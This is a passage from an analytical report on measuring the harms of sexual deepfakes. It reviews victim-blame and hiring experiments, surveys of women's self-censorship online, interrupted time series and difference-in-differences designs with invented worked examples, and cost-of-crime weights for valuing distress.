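All of these experiments used fakes in which somebody says something. Sexual deepfakes contain no statement that a fact-checker could refute, and researchers who study them have mostly looked at whether people blame the victim.

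Eaton, Scott and colleagues, in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, showed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia a nude image of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. A graphic designer had made the six images with AI, and none showed a real person. Participants knew this. The researchers asked them to imagine that somebody had taken a clothed photograph of the person from their social media page, used an app to make them appear nude and shared the result. Participants had no reason to think that the person had posed nude, so any blame they expressed did not depend on believing the picture.

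Participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 5, including one that the person "shouldn't have posed for the original photograph" if they didn't want a deepfake made from it. Blame of the victim for the creation of the image averaged about 2.4, compared with about 4.3 for the perpetrator's responsibility and 4.1 for the harm to the victim. So most participants held the perpetrator responsible rather than the victim. But some must have rated the victim's blame above the midpoint, because the standard deviation was about 1.2, and scores between 1 and 3 that average 2.4 can't vary that much.

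Americans blamed the victim more (2.58) than Britons (2.26) or Australians (2.32) did. Eaton and colleagues expected people to blame women more than men and Black victims more than others, but found neither effect. They found that Americans thought creating the image harmed the Black woman less (3.78) than the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). People who underestimate a victim's suffering may be slower to help her, though the researchers didn't measure that.

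People can also blame victims other than the person whose face appears. In *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ*, 321 people read short descriptions of cases in which a perpetrator used either the victim's face or the victim's body, and the victim either was or wasn't a sex worker. They considered the act equally criminal in every case, but how much they blamed the victim and how much harm they expected depended on which victim they read about.

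We can't infer a reputational cost from these scores. Eaton and colleagues had no group that saw an ordinary photograph of the same person, so they can't say whether the deepfake lowered anyone's opinion of her. They also had no group that imagined a real nude. Research on real images suggests that people blame victims more if they took the pictures themselves, so the victim of a deepfake, who took none, might be blamed less. Blame also isn't the same as bad treatment. A manager might think an employee careless with her photographs and still promote her, while another might not blame her at all but pass her over because he finds her presence awkward.

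### Sanctions in Bangladesh

*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 women and describes how people treated one victim, Riya, a 23-year-old student who was active in several voluntary organisations. Some of her peers put her face into sexually explicit images and circulated them among other students, and the images soon reached her friends and relatives. People pressured her to resign from every organisation she belonged to. Her mother told her to give up her studies and leave the campus.

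These harms are serious, and a researcher could count them without a rating scale. It is much less clear that they occurred without anyone believing the images were real. Sultana and colleagues write that women faced blame and sanctions "even when content was known to be fake", but Riya's story doesn't include what the other students or her mother thought the images were. Several of the women they quote describe the opposite. One said that when a deepfake of a girl spreads, everyone immediately thinks she must be "bad". Another, who works for a charity across the country, said that most people don't know such content can exist.

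The interviews show why belief may matter less in some places than in others. If a community ties a woman's honour to whether people talk about her, the talk itself damages it. An organisation might drop Riya to protect its own name, even if its leaders believed nothing that was said about her. Victims also face blame. One woman said that police ask them why they put their photos on social media in the first place. To find out which of these explanations fits, an interviewer would have to ask the people who imposed the sanctions what they thought they were looking at.

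### Votes and jobs

Candidate ratings are closer to a real decision. In a preregistered American experiment, 1,904 people saw a mock social media feed containing either explicit AI-generated images of an invented politician or other pictures. Those who saw the explicit images rated the politician as less trustworthy, less competent and less of a leader, and were less willing to vote for them. The finding is evidence of harm without belief only for participants who realised the images were fake, but it suggests that sexual deepfakes can lose politicians votes as well as dignity.

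No published experiment appears to test whether employers turn down a candidate because of a sexual image they know to be fake. This is a serious gap, because losing work is among the harms that victims fear most, and a court could put a monetary value on it.

Hiring experiments with ordinary social media content give some reason for concern. In one, unappealing content lowered a candidate's rating by as much as having nine fewer years of work experience would have, and the findings held for both experienced recruiters and the general public. Candidates with no social media profile also did badly, so a victim who closes her accounts to escape the images may also hurt her chances of being hired. In a 2018 survey, 70% of American recruiters said they had looked up candidates on social media, and more than half of those had rejected somebody over what they found. But recruiters presumably thought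 that the candidates had posted this material themselves. They can learn nothing about a candidate's judgement from a known fake, and many would probably try to ignore it. An experiment would have to test whether they succeed.

### A design for measuring the cost

Such an experiment could ask participants to choose between two equally qualified job applicants. All participants see the same applications, but the experimenter randomly varies what else they learn about one applicant, here called Anna. The percentages in the table are invented.

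| Group | What participants see besides the applications | Share who choose Anna |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | Nothing | 50% |
| Neutral fake | A labelled AI picture of Anna at a desk | 50% |
| Told only | A note that somebody made a fake nude of her | 47% |
| Labelled fake | The fake nude, with the label | 42% |

The group with no exposure provides the baseline that the Pelosi and Buma experiment lacked. The total harm to Anna is 50 − 42 = 8 percentage points. Three of those points come from knowing that somebody targeted her, which might reflect blame or a wish to avoid trouble. The other five come from seeing the picture. The neutral fake tests whether people dislike any applicant who appears in an AI picture, and in this example they don't.

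The hiring choice matters because people may not admit to holding a fake nude against someone, or may not know that they do. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* raises a similar problem with labels, where a rating given afterwards can't separate a change in what people see from a change in what they are willing to say. Participants might even rate Anna more warmly out of sympathy and then hire the other applicant. Ratings still help explain the choice, so participants should rate Anna's competence, her trustworthiness and how much they would respect her as a colleague, and then answer Eaton and colleagues' questions about blame.

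The label should say that the picture is fake, without a "likely". Some participants will doubt the label anyway, but researchers can calculate the most that they could contribute to the effect, as with the councillor's ratings. If 5% of the last group say afterwards that the picture might be real, those people can account for at most five of the eight points, so at least three must come from people who knew it was fake.

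Choices between two applicants need large samples. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who choose Anna in the two groups. Detecting the fall from 50% to 42% takes about 605 people per group. Detecting the fall from 50% to 47% takes about 4,350, so a small study that finds no effect of merely being told about a fake would prove very little.

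Anna can't be a real applicant, because the experiment would then cause her the harm it is meant to measure. The obvious solution is to invent an adult, as Eaton and colleagues did, but that brings back the problem with John Carter. Participants who know that Anna is invented have no reason to feel awkward about working with her. If an ethics committee agrees, researchers could let participants think she is real and explain afterwards. Either way, they should warn participants beforehand that they may see nudity. Recruiters would be better participants than the general public, although few will have half an hour to spare.

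The experiment also needs a delayed follow-up, because the damage to Pelosi and Buma had mostly gone within a week. Researchers should randomly assign participants to choose immediately, after a week or after a month, because many people asked to choose twice will repeat their first answer to seem consistent. If a fifth of participants drop out before the follow-up, a group that needs 605 people has to start with about 756. Those who return should say again whether they think the picture was real, because they may remember Anna's picture longer than its label.

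## Measuring chilling effects

A chilling effect consists of things that people did not do. A woman who thinks about posting a holiday photograph and decides against it leaves no record of her decision, and nobody can tell from a quiet account whether its owner is frightened, busy or bored. A researcher wants to know

C = Y₀ − Y₁

where Y₁ is the amount of lawful speech or participation that took place, and Y₀ is the amount that would have taken place if nobody had feared abuse. Researchers can often simply count Y₁. Nobody can observe Y₀, so they have to estimate it.

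The number of posts can stay the same while people give up something important. A councillor may stop writing about migration and write about her dog instead. Someone who moves her holiday pictures from X to a private group still shares them but loses part of her audience. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand which activity to measure, such as public posts that show the user's face.

### Depicted people and people who fear being next

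Some people withdraw because a fake depicts them, and others because they have heard about it happening to somebody else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sexual deepfakes depict 100 of the 10,000 women in a town, and that 40 of those 100 stop posting pictures. Of the other 9,900, 3% (297 women) stop because they fear being next. The women who weren't depicted are less than a tenth as likely to stop as those who were, but they make up 88% of the women who stop, and a study limited to victims would miss them.

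News coverage usually reaches many more people than the images do. Horizon's *The impact of online misogyny and sexism on participation and wellbeing* (2026), a British university report, observes that the media use surveys of online misogyny to present women as targets, and that women legitimately feel vulnerable. Coverage may therefore add to the fear that later surveys measure. A questionnaire should ask respondents whether they have been depicted in such images, whether they know someone who has, and whether they have only read about it.

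Some of this fear, like some of the victims' distress, depends on whether people would believe the fake. One of the Bangladeshi women Sultana and colleagues interviewed wondered how she would even talk to her parents if it happened to her. A survey could separate the fear that a fake would be believed from the rest by asking, "Would you post this picture if you were certain everyone would recognise a fake made from it?"

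### What surveys of women find

Most of the evidence comes from asking people. *The Chilling* (Posetti, Shabbir and colleagues, 2021), written for UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, reports a 2020 survey of journalists. UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, commissioned a similar survey in late 2025 that also included activists, writers and other public communicators. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the women surveyed reacted to online violence. Deutscher Frauenrat's *Digitale Gewalt lässt Frauen online verstummen* reports on German women in general, few of whom are public figures.

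| Survey | Sample | Main result on chilling | Cause named in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 2020 | 901 journalists in 125 countries | 30% of women self-censored on social media | Any online violence |
| UN Women, 2025 | 641 women in 119 countries | 41% self-censor on social media and 19% at work | Any online violence |
| Deutscher Frauenrat, 2026 | 1,380 women aged 18 to 74, representative of Germany | Two thirds have changed their behaviour online | Worry about digital violence |

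In the first survey, a smaller group, 20%, withdrew from all online interaction, according to dig.watch's *Research highlights trends in online violence against women journalists*.

None of these results isolates the effect of deepfakes. In the 2025 survey, 6% of the 641 women (about 38) said that somebody had targeted them with deepfakes or manipulated images, and 41% (about 263) said that they had censored themselves. Posetti and colleagues don't report how many of the 38 censored themselves, but even if all of them did, they would be only about one in seven of the women who did. The others may still have feared deepfakes, but the survey can't show whether they did.

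*Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that 24% of the women had experienced online violence that involved AI. That category is broader than deepfakes, and some women may have guessed, since the question included the phrase "to the best of your knowledge".

The wording of the self-censorship question is also ambiguous. Respondents ticked "I self-censor on social media" in a list of reactions to "the online violence I experience". A tick could mean that a woman kept one joke to herself or that she stayed silent for a year. It could also mean that she was reacting to past abuse or trying to prevent more, and Posetti and colleagues describe the 41% in both ways.

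It isn't clear which women the self-censorship percentage describes. About 75% of the women journalists had experienced online violence in their work, but the 45% who reported self-censorship are a share of nearly all the women journalists in the survey. If only women who had experienced violence ticked the box, about 60% of that group reported censoring themselves.

### Did self-censorship rise by half?

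The share of surveyed women journalists who reported self-censoring on social media rose from 30% in 2020 (714 respondents) to 45% in 2025 (351 respondents). A difference that large would almost never arise by chance between two random samples from the same population, but these samples weren't random. The 2025 survey's organisers distributed it through professional networks, asked people to pass it on, and invited 2020 participants who had agreed to further research. Posetti and colleagues state that the results are "not generalizable".

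Such recruitment could bias the figure in either direction. A journalist who has suffered abuse has more reason to answer a long questionnaire about it, but one who left the profession because of it may no longer get the invitation. In 2025, 1,588 people gave valid responses, but the analysis covers only the 874 who answered all the key questions. If people who had never experienced online violence lost interest sooner, the remaining sample would show more chilling than the original one.

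The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence rose only from 73% to 75% between the surveys. If the rise in self-censorship is real, it must come mostly from something other than more women being affected. The abuse may have become more frightening, since the share who linked it to attacks or harassment offline rose from 20% to 42%. Or journalists may only have become more willing to admit that they hold back.

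Deepfakes are unlikely to explain much of the rise directly, because only 4.5% of the women journalists had been targets. The Grok episode can't explain any of it, since the survey closed on 13 November 2025, more than a month before the episode began.

### Women in general, young women and politicians

The German survey is better evidence on the fear of becoming a target, because its respondents are a representative sample and many have presumably never been targets of online abuse. *Digitale sexualisierte Gewalt* (Sittenauer, 2026) reports that 67% share fewer pictures and less personal information. According to ntv's *Frauenrat* (2026), many women say less online even if they have only heard of other people's cases. The women's council behind the survey calls this "preventive self-restriction".

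Over three quarters of young women restrict what they do online, and one in five women aged 18 to 39 has encountered sexual deepfakes of herself. If both figures cover the same ages, at least 55% of young women restrict what they do online without knowing of any sexual deepfake of themselves. However, some of these women have experienced other abuse, such as somebody spreading their real intimate pictures.

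The one-in-five figure is surprisingly high compared with the 3.8% of women of all ages who reported AI-generated abuse in the survey of Australia, Britain and the United States published in November 2026. Deepfakes may be more common among young Germans, or some respondents may have interpreted the question loosely.

In Britain, the charity Refuge and the End Violence Against Women Coalition published a joint report in September 2026 that included a nationally representative survey of 2,000 women aged 16 and over, as described in Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Violated and Unsafe'* (2026). Among those aged 16 to 24, 47% had experienced some form of online violence and 31% some form of image-based sexual abuse, a category that includes real images. The report concludes that many women treat abuse as an "accepted risk" of being online.

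That phrase is weaker evidence of chilling than it may seem, because people who accept a risk often carry on despite it. One victim, whom Tech Times UK calls Jane, did move more of her life offline, but she did so after hackers stole real intimate pictures from her private messages. Her case is evidence about image-based abuse in general, so a count of withdrawals caused by fakes should exclude it.

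In surveys of politicians, it is hard to separate the effect of online abuse from that of everything else that might put people off politics. HateAid's *Angegriffen und alleingelassen* (2025) reports on a non-representative sample of 1,114 politically engaged people in Germany. Of those who had experienced digital violence, 71% had also experienced violence offline, compared with 47% of the others. If more people in the first group leave politics, the reason could be the digital violence, the offline violence, or both. Researchers would at least have to compare people with similar experiences offline.

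*Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) describes sexualised attacks on prominent women as designed to deter them from participating. That intent is a good reason to look for a chilling effect, but it doesn't establish how often the attacks succeed.

### Whether people do what they report

People can sincerely say they post less when they post as much as ever, perhaps because they remember a picture they held back better than the ones they shared. Others may have become more cautious without noticing.

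Researchers can check survey answers by asking respondents for permission to count their posts. Suppose 55 of 100 women who say they post fewer pictures really do, but 35 of 100 similar women who say nothing has changed also post fewer. The answers are then somewhat informative, but much less than the survey alone suggests, because over a third of the women would probably have posted less anyway.

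More concrete questions would also help, such as "In the past four weeks, how many pictures did you decide not to post because somebody might alter them?" People can remember a period that short and answer with a number. Their answers would also cover decisions not to post, which don't appear in any record of posts. Researchers could repeat the question every month to see whether the number rises after an incident.

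### Counting behaviour

The number of posts, the most obvious thing to count, varies for many reasons. People share more pictures at Christmas and on holiday, and platforms change what they promote. Counting new posts also misses people deleting old photographs.

People change their profile photographs less often, so a change is more informative. Software can detect whether a picture contains a face without identifying anybody. A woman who replaces her photograph with a drawing may still argue about politics as before, so researchers should record this as a smaller loss than if she had stopped posting.

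Account deletion is more drastic, but from outside, a deleted account can look much like a suspended one. Deleted accounts also disappear from any sample drawn later. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 women post a photograph in a typical month. After an attack, 100 of the 1,000 close their accounts, and 60% of the remaining 900 continue to post. A researcher who samples only the surviving accounts finds no change, even though the number of women who post has fallen from 600 to 540. The list of accounts therefore has to date from before the attack.

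Fontana and colleagues couldn't have detected such a loss, because they sampled current conversations with Grok, and a woman who had left X or stopped posting would have been less likely to appear in them.

Candidacies matter more than any of these, and they are public, but lists of candidates leave out people who considered standing for a council and decided against it. Researchers would have to find potential candidates beforehand, for example among party members, and ask them again after nominations close. They could also check whether the sitting politicians in the audit of European parliaments stand again. If a fifth of the other women stood down, a comparison with the 138 exposed women would probably detect a difference if a third of the exposed women stood down, but would probably miss it if a quarter did.

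Even then, comparing how often exposed women and the rest stand again could mislead. Shultz found that holding a more visible office increases a politician's exposure to deepfakes. If prominent politicians are also more likely to seek another term, exposed women might stand again as often as the rest even though deepfakes had driven some of them out.

### Penney's study of Wikipedia

Fear of surveillance can also silence people, and a well-known study of it offers a model for measuring the effect of fear of fakes. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the U.S. National Security Agency. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reasoned that people might then avoid reading about terrorism, even though this was lawful. In a 2016 study, Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The topics came from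 a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

The method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

Yₜ = a + bt + cAₜ + d(t − t₀)Aₜ

Here Y is the number of views in month t, t₀ is the month of the event, and A is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The immediate jump is c, and the change in slope is d. Penney found that views fell immediately by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and that their rising trend turned downwards.

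The study is strong mainly because it didn't rely on people to report their own fear. Readers didn't know that anyone would analyse their behaviour, and they couldn't have changed it in advance because the disclosures came as a surprise.

Critics focused on the trend lines. Traffic to articles about terrorism follows the news, and a few busy months shortly before June 2013 can make the earlier trend look steeper and the later fall larger. The article on Hamas, for instance, had a spike in November 2012 during fighting in Gaza, and Penney repeated the analysis without that article. Page views also can't show why people stopped reading, since some may have been frightened and others may have lost interest in terrorism. Penney compared the articles with less sensitive ones, which helps to rule out a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic but not a decline in interest in terrorism.

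### A worked example with a comparison group

For synthetic images, researchers can build the comparison into the main calculation. In a hypothetical example, they follow 1,000 accounts of women whose photographs were altered and 1,000 similar accounts with no altered photographs. The table shows the share of each group that posted at least one photograph in a month.

| Group | Month before | Month after | Change |
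|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed accounts | 60% | 48% | −12 points |
| Comparison accounts | 58% | 54% | −4 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other, just as the persuasion test does with its control group:

E = (48 − 60) − (54 − 58) = −8

The excess fall is 8 percentage points, or 80 accounts. A before-and-after comparison of the exposed group alone would have given 120 accounts, because it would have counted a decline that also happened elsewhere as an effect of the images. Comparing the two groups only in the second month would have given 60, because the exposed group started higher.

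If each of the four percentages came from a separate random sample of this size, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points either way, so the true figure could be between about 20 and 140 accounts. Following the same accounts over time usually narrows this range, because most people's habits don't change much from month to month.

The calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the images, posting in the exposed group would have fallen by the same 4 points as in the comparison group. Researchers can't observe whether that is true, but they can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier months. If they didn't, the estimate is suspect. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible, but something else could still have affected only one group in the month of the attack.

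Comparing the two groups can overstate the effect of altered photographs, because the people who make them need a picture to alter and may pick women who have just posted several. Someone who shared unusually many photographs in December will probably share fewer in January even if nobody alters them. If this alone would have lowered the exposed group's share by 3 points more than the comparison group's, the images caused a fall of only 5 points, or 50 accounts. Choosing comparison accounts that had been equally active just before the attack would remove much of this bias.

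### When fear spreads to the comparison group

The comparison accounts may belong to women who have read about the attacks and are afraid of being next. Suppose that 3 of their 4 points come from this fear and only 1 point from ordinary decline. Without the images, the exposed group would also have fallen by 1 point, so its true loss is 11 points, or 110 accounts. The calculation still gives 8 because it treats the comparison group's fear as part of the normal trend:

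E = e − s = 11 − 3 = 8

where e is the fall that the images caused among exposed accounts and s is the fall they caused among comparison accounts, both as positive numbers. The researchers have missed 30 exposed accounts and another 30 in the comparison group. If fear had spread evenly to everyone, the estimate would be zero even though both groups had gone quiet. Difference-in-differences is therefore poorly suited to measuring the fear of being next unless the comparison group is beyond that fear's reach.

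A comparison group that resembles the targets but is unaffected by the fear is hard to find. Men on X are less likely targets, but their posting may follow a different pattern. Women on another platform may have read the same news. Women in a country where few people use X are less exposed to the fear, but they have different holidays, elections and weather. The most sensible approach is to use several comparison groups and report all the results. If the estimated effect is larger with comparison groups further from the attacks, the fear has probably spread to the closer groups.

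Spillover can also make the estimated loss among exposed women too large. This happens if women in the comparison group, who have not been targeted, post more pictures in solidarity.

### After the Grok images

No published study appears to have measured whether women posted less, or left X, after the Grok episode. The evidence is anecdotal. Petter chose to stay on X, but wrote in *If women quit X because of Grok's deepfake nudes, the predators win* that women were abandoning it. Grok users altered pictures of Daisy Dixon in gym gear and a bikini. An AFP story carried by SpaceDaily describes her as active on social media, with more than 34,000 followers on X. She could easily remain active but stop posting such pictures, and a count of her posts wouldn't reveal the change.

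The German survey came out nine months after the episode, but it doesn't isolate X or Grok, and there is no earlier measurement to compare its result with. It makes some withdrawal plausible but doesn't show how much of it was related to Grok.

Anyone with suitable data could still study the effect, because the dates of the episode are clear. Researchers could take a list of women's accounts from early December 2025 and compare how many pictures the women posted on X and on another platform. This would control for illness, holidays and much else that affects how often a person posts. They would also need figures from the previous winter, because people share many pictures at New Year and fewer afterwards.

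This design would exaggerate the loss if women moved their pictures from one platform to the other, because each picture that moved would count twice. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's synthetic control has the same weakness. Researchers would also need data that X is reluctant to share, and some of the people in the data would have deliberately made themselves harder to find. Platforms could reduce the intrusion on their privacy by releasing only weekly totals for large groups.

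### When withdrawal is prudent

Some withdrawal is sensible. Shultz notes that governments around the world are advising parents, schools and sports teams to be careful with photographs of children. A mother who stops posting pictures of her daughter in a swimsuit may be happy with that decision, and it would be odd to say she had been silenced.

A sensible precaution can still involve a loss. A shopkeeper who installs shutters after a series of burglaries is acting prudently, but the shutters are still part of the cost of burglary. Likewise, a woman who stops posting pictures of her paintings because she appears in the pictures has lost something, even if she was right to worry. One useful question is, "If this risk disappeared tomorrow, would you go back to what you did before?" Someone who answers no has good reasons of her own for the change, so it shouldn't count as a continuing chilling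 effect.

The German figure of 67% mixes such cases because it combines sharing fewer pictures with sharing less personal information. Leaving a home address off a public profile is usually sensible anyway. A better survey would list specific activities and ask how much respondents miss each one.

Precautions also differ in how much protection they give. A private person with few pictures online may reduce her risk by removing them. A politician who deleted every holiday picture would be hardly any safer, because, as Shultz points out, her official portrait is enough to make a deepfake.

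Sometimes other people press victims to withdraw. In the UN Women survey, 24% of the women who had gone to the police said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects or taking a less visible role at work. Posetti and colleagues see this as another way of silencing women. A study should record such advice because the remedy is better policing, which wouldn't help a woman who withdrew on her own initiative.

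The losses can go well beyond photographs. One journalist and community organiser said in the survey that she had resigned from her job under the pressure of online violence and was living on rice porridge. An Indian environmental journalist described withdrawing from investigative work after online groups called her a traitor and people confronted her relatives. Her case probably depended on people believing the accusation, and neither woman mentioned deepfakes. But counting the accounts that stopped posting would give each of them the same weight as somebody who only stopped posting selfies.

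### When laws silence satire

Laws against fakes can also make people give up lawful speech. A comedian who makes AI videos of politicians may stop because a lawyer's letter would be expensive, even if the videos are legal. Some respondents to the UN Women survey said that those in power could abuse cyber laws. People in this position fear a penalty or a removal notice, but the loss is of the same kind, and researchers should measure it the same way.

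In the United States, platforms have had to remove sexual deepfakes on request since May 2026. Suppose researchers follow 500 accounts that used to post AI parodies of politicians and 500 that post drawn cartoons. The share that post any satire in a month falls from 50% to 41% in the first group and from 50% to 47% in the second. The first group's share falls by 6 points more, which is 30 accounts. (These numbers are invented too.) Comparing the groups helps account for elections, which affect both, but the cartoonists may also have become nervous, in which case the true loss is larger.

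Counting only AI parodies might have made the fall in satire look much worse, because some satirists would have switched to drawing. They would have lost a technique they liked, which is a smaller loss than giving up satire. Posts that platforms wrongly removed need a separate count, because their makers did publish them. Unlawful sexual deepfakes labelled as parody also need one, because the law was meant to stop them.

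Researchers should apply the same standard of proof to the claim that deepfakes silence women and the claim that laws against deepfakes silence comedians. If a survey answer such as "I self-censor" isn't enough evidence for one claim, it isn't enough for the other, and researchers need to look at what people in both groups actually posted.

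## Combining the measures and applying them to an AI product

Suppose openly fake nudes of 12 girls circulate at a school of 600 pupils, 300 of them girls. A month later, seven of the 12 score above the cut-off on a distress scale. At a similar school without such images, a quarter of the girls do, so researchers would expect three of the 12 to do so anyway, which leaves four excess cases. Over the same month, 60 of the 300 girls stop posting photographs of themselves, 24 more than the 36 expected from the comparison school. A belief-based measure records zero because everybody knows that the pictures are fake.

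The case is invented, but the problem is common. A head teacher, a regulator or the company behind the app may want a single number for the harm, and the obvious ways to calculate it are wrong.

### Why four and 24 do not make 28

A case of distress and a girl no longer posting photographs are different kinds of harm, so adding the number of cases of each doesn't give a meaningful total.

Even as a count of people harmed, 28 may be too high, because it counts a girl in the pictures twice if she is distressed and also stops posting. By these two measures, the images harmed 24 people if all four excess cases of distress are among the 24, and 28 if none are.

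Researchers can't settle this by comparing lists of names, because they know which seven girls passed the cut-off but not which three would have passed it anyway. Those three may also be more distressed than they would otherwise have been, and the count of excess cases doesn't include that harm. The school should offer help to all 12 girls, whatever the statistics show.

The figure of four is also uncertain. If each of the 12 had a one-in-four chance of passing the cut-off without the images, the number who would have passed could easily be anywhere from zero to six. The images may therefore have caused between one and seven cases.

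A better way to count people is to give every girl at both schools the same questionnaire and count those who report at least one of the two problems. If 125 girls do so at the affected school and 95 at the other, the excess is 30 people. The excess can be larger than 28 because girls who were not depicted can also be distressed.

Separate harms can also be worse together than the sum of each alone. Gann and Cohen (2024), in *Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Intimate Partner Violence (IPV)*, surveyed 2,521 American adults about image-based abuse with real or fake images, cyberstalking, and doxing (publishing someone's private details). They asked each victim about costs only once, because people who had suffered several kinds of abuse would struggle to say which kind had led to a particular expense, such as a therapy bill. Victims of only one kind lost an average of $3,113 for image abuse,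 $4,264 for cyberstalking and $5,332 for doxing. These add up to $12,709, but victims of two or more kinds lost an average of $24,848. Only 94 people were in this last group, so the true average could be as low as $9,000, which is less than the sum. They may also have faced more determined abusers.

### A profile or an index

The safest way to report the school's results is a profile, which keeps the figures apart.

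| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Change in belief | 0 |
| Girls depicted without consent | 12 |
| Excess cases of distress among them | 4 (plausibly 1 to 7) |
| Girls who stopped posting photographs, beyond those expected | 24 of 300 |
| Reputational cost | Not measured |

The last row of the table is a good reason to prefer a profile to a single index. It shows that nobody tested whether classmates think less of the 12 girls, whereas a single index usually counts an unmeasured effect as zero.

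But a profile isn't always enough to make a choice. Suppose a second school has eight excess cases of distress and six excess cases of girls who stopped posting, and the local authority can afford a counsellor for only one of the schools. Whoever chooses the school has to decide how much distress matters compared with stopping posting, even if they never write down a weight.

Police researchers have built an index of this kind for crime. Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* explains that the index scores each offence by the starting point for sentencing, converted into days in prison. Homicide starts at 15 years, so it scores 5,475. The weights are public and consistent, but they depend on the offence rather than its effects. Making a fake nude would score the same whether the girl in it was unbothered or stopped eating, and the 24 girls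 who stopped posting would add nothing to the score, since nobody committed an offence against them.

### Severity ratings

The simplest way to get weights is to ask people how bad each effect is. Suppose a panel rates a case of distress at 60 out of 100 and giving up posting photographs at 10. The first school then scores 4 × 60 + 24 × 10 = 480 and the second 8 × 60 + 6 × 10 = 540, so the second gets the counsellor. If the panel had rated giving up posting at 20, the first school would have scored 720 and the second 600, so the first would have got the counsellor even though the effects at both schools were the same.

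A panel that rates one effect 60 and another 10 also may not think the first is six times as bad. It is better to ask the panel directly how many girls would have to stop posting to equal the harm of one case of distress. The answers still depend on who is on the panel. Adults who never post photographs of themselves may think that the 24 girls have lost very little.

### Health-loss weights

Health economists multiply how much a condition reduces someone's quality of life by how long it lasts. On this scale 0 is full health, 1 is death, and the result is in years of healthy life. If each of the four excess cases has an assumed weight of 0.15 and lasts half a year, the loss is

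4 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.3 healthy years

The weight is reasonable for mild depression. *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026), a Home Office report on England and Wales, uses 14.5% for a mild episode. It values a healthy year at £70,000, which would make the loss at the school £21,000.

This leaves out the 24 girls who stopped posting, because giving up a hobby is not an illness. Some of them may be afraid, though, and Haslam and colleagues give fear after a crime a weight of 3% and a duration of 15 months. If all 24 were that afraid, they would lose 24 × 0.03 × 1.25 = 0.9 healthy years, three times as much as the girls with clinical symptoms. The total would rise from 0.3 to 1.2 years, or £84,000. With a weight of 1% for fear, it would be 0.6 years. A small weight has a large effect when it applies to many people, and it is hard to justify any particular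 value here because the 3% comes from mild anxiety disorder, not caution about photographs.

Health-loss weights undervalue the harm to people who are humiliated but not ill. Haslam and colleagues estimate the cost of fear, depression and anxiety, but not shame, and they leave out emotions such as shock because they have no weights for those emotions.

### The cost of a crime

Officials often estimate the cost of a crime from the average cost of similar crimes. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), an impact assessment for new offences in England and Wales, uses this method for taking or sharing intimate images without consent, including altered images. It bases its estimate on "other sexual offences" (those other than rape) and puts the emotional harm at £3,700 per victim, in 2015–16 prices.

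The assessment's final sum leaves out this figure. It includes the cost of extra prosecutions, prison sentences and legal aid, but lists the avoided distress as a benefit without a price, giving a net value of minus £26.09 million over ten years. Because the total omits that benefit, it doesn't show that the new offences would leave the country worse off. If each prevented case is valued at £3,700, preventing about 7,050 cases over the ten years would cover the whole cost, ignoring inflation and discounting. That is roughly 700 a year, or 7% of the 9,630 reports that the Law Commission expected the police to receive annually.

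Similarly, the Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) puts the cost of a package of criminal-law changes, including offences of taking intimate images, at £97.0 million, mostly for police, courts and prisons, but reports that it could not identify any monetised benefits. The package also covers drink spiking and child abduction, so the total doesn't show how much of the cost relates to images. Leaving a benefit unpriced is more honest than inventing a price, but it omits the harm to victims from the figure that busy readers are most likely to remember.

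The borrowed £3,700 has problems of its own. In the 2026 update, Haslam and colleagues put the physical and emotional harm of an "other sexual offence" at £4,210. Most of it comes from three emotional harms:

| Harm | Share of victims | Cost per case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 23% | £2,620 | £603 |
| Depression | 8% | £5,920 | £474 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | 18% | £14,660 | £2,639 |

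Physical injuries add less than £30, and the remaining £470 or so presumably comes from harms whose frequency the published tables omit. Anxiety makes up over 60% of the £4,210, and its cost depends heavily on how long it lasts. Haslam and colleagues assume it lasts three years after a violent crime and two months after a non-violent one. They class these offences as "semi-violent" and use the average, about 19 months.

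The non-violent durations would be the natural choice for a fake nude, which involves no physical violence. With them, the three emotional harms would cost about £1,020 per victim instead of £3,720. With the violent durations, they would cost about £6,370, roughly six times as much. None of the durations comes from people who had found a fake nude of themselves online. These victims may worry for longer than burglary victims do, because copies can keep turning up.

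The durations also enter the total twice, because Haslam and colleagues use them, with the same quality-of-life losses, to estimate both the harm to victims' health and their lost productivity at work. An error in the assumed duration of anxiety would therefore distort both figures in the same direction, even though Haslam and colleagues cite research that finds little overlap between the value of health and the value of output.

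The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) gives the latest total for such an offence, £6,030. The largest items are £4,210 for harm to the victim, £990 in lost output and £400 for health services.

Applying the harm figure to the school gives 12 × £4,210 = £50,520. The multiplier is 12 because £4,210 is an average over all victims, including those who suffered no lasting harm. Multiplying it by only the four excess cases would account for the unharmed girls twice. The lost-output figure suits the school badly because it is based on wages, which most pupils don't earn, so two weeks of missed lessons would add nothing to it.

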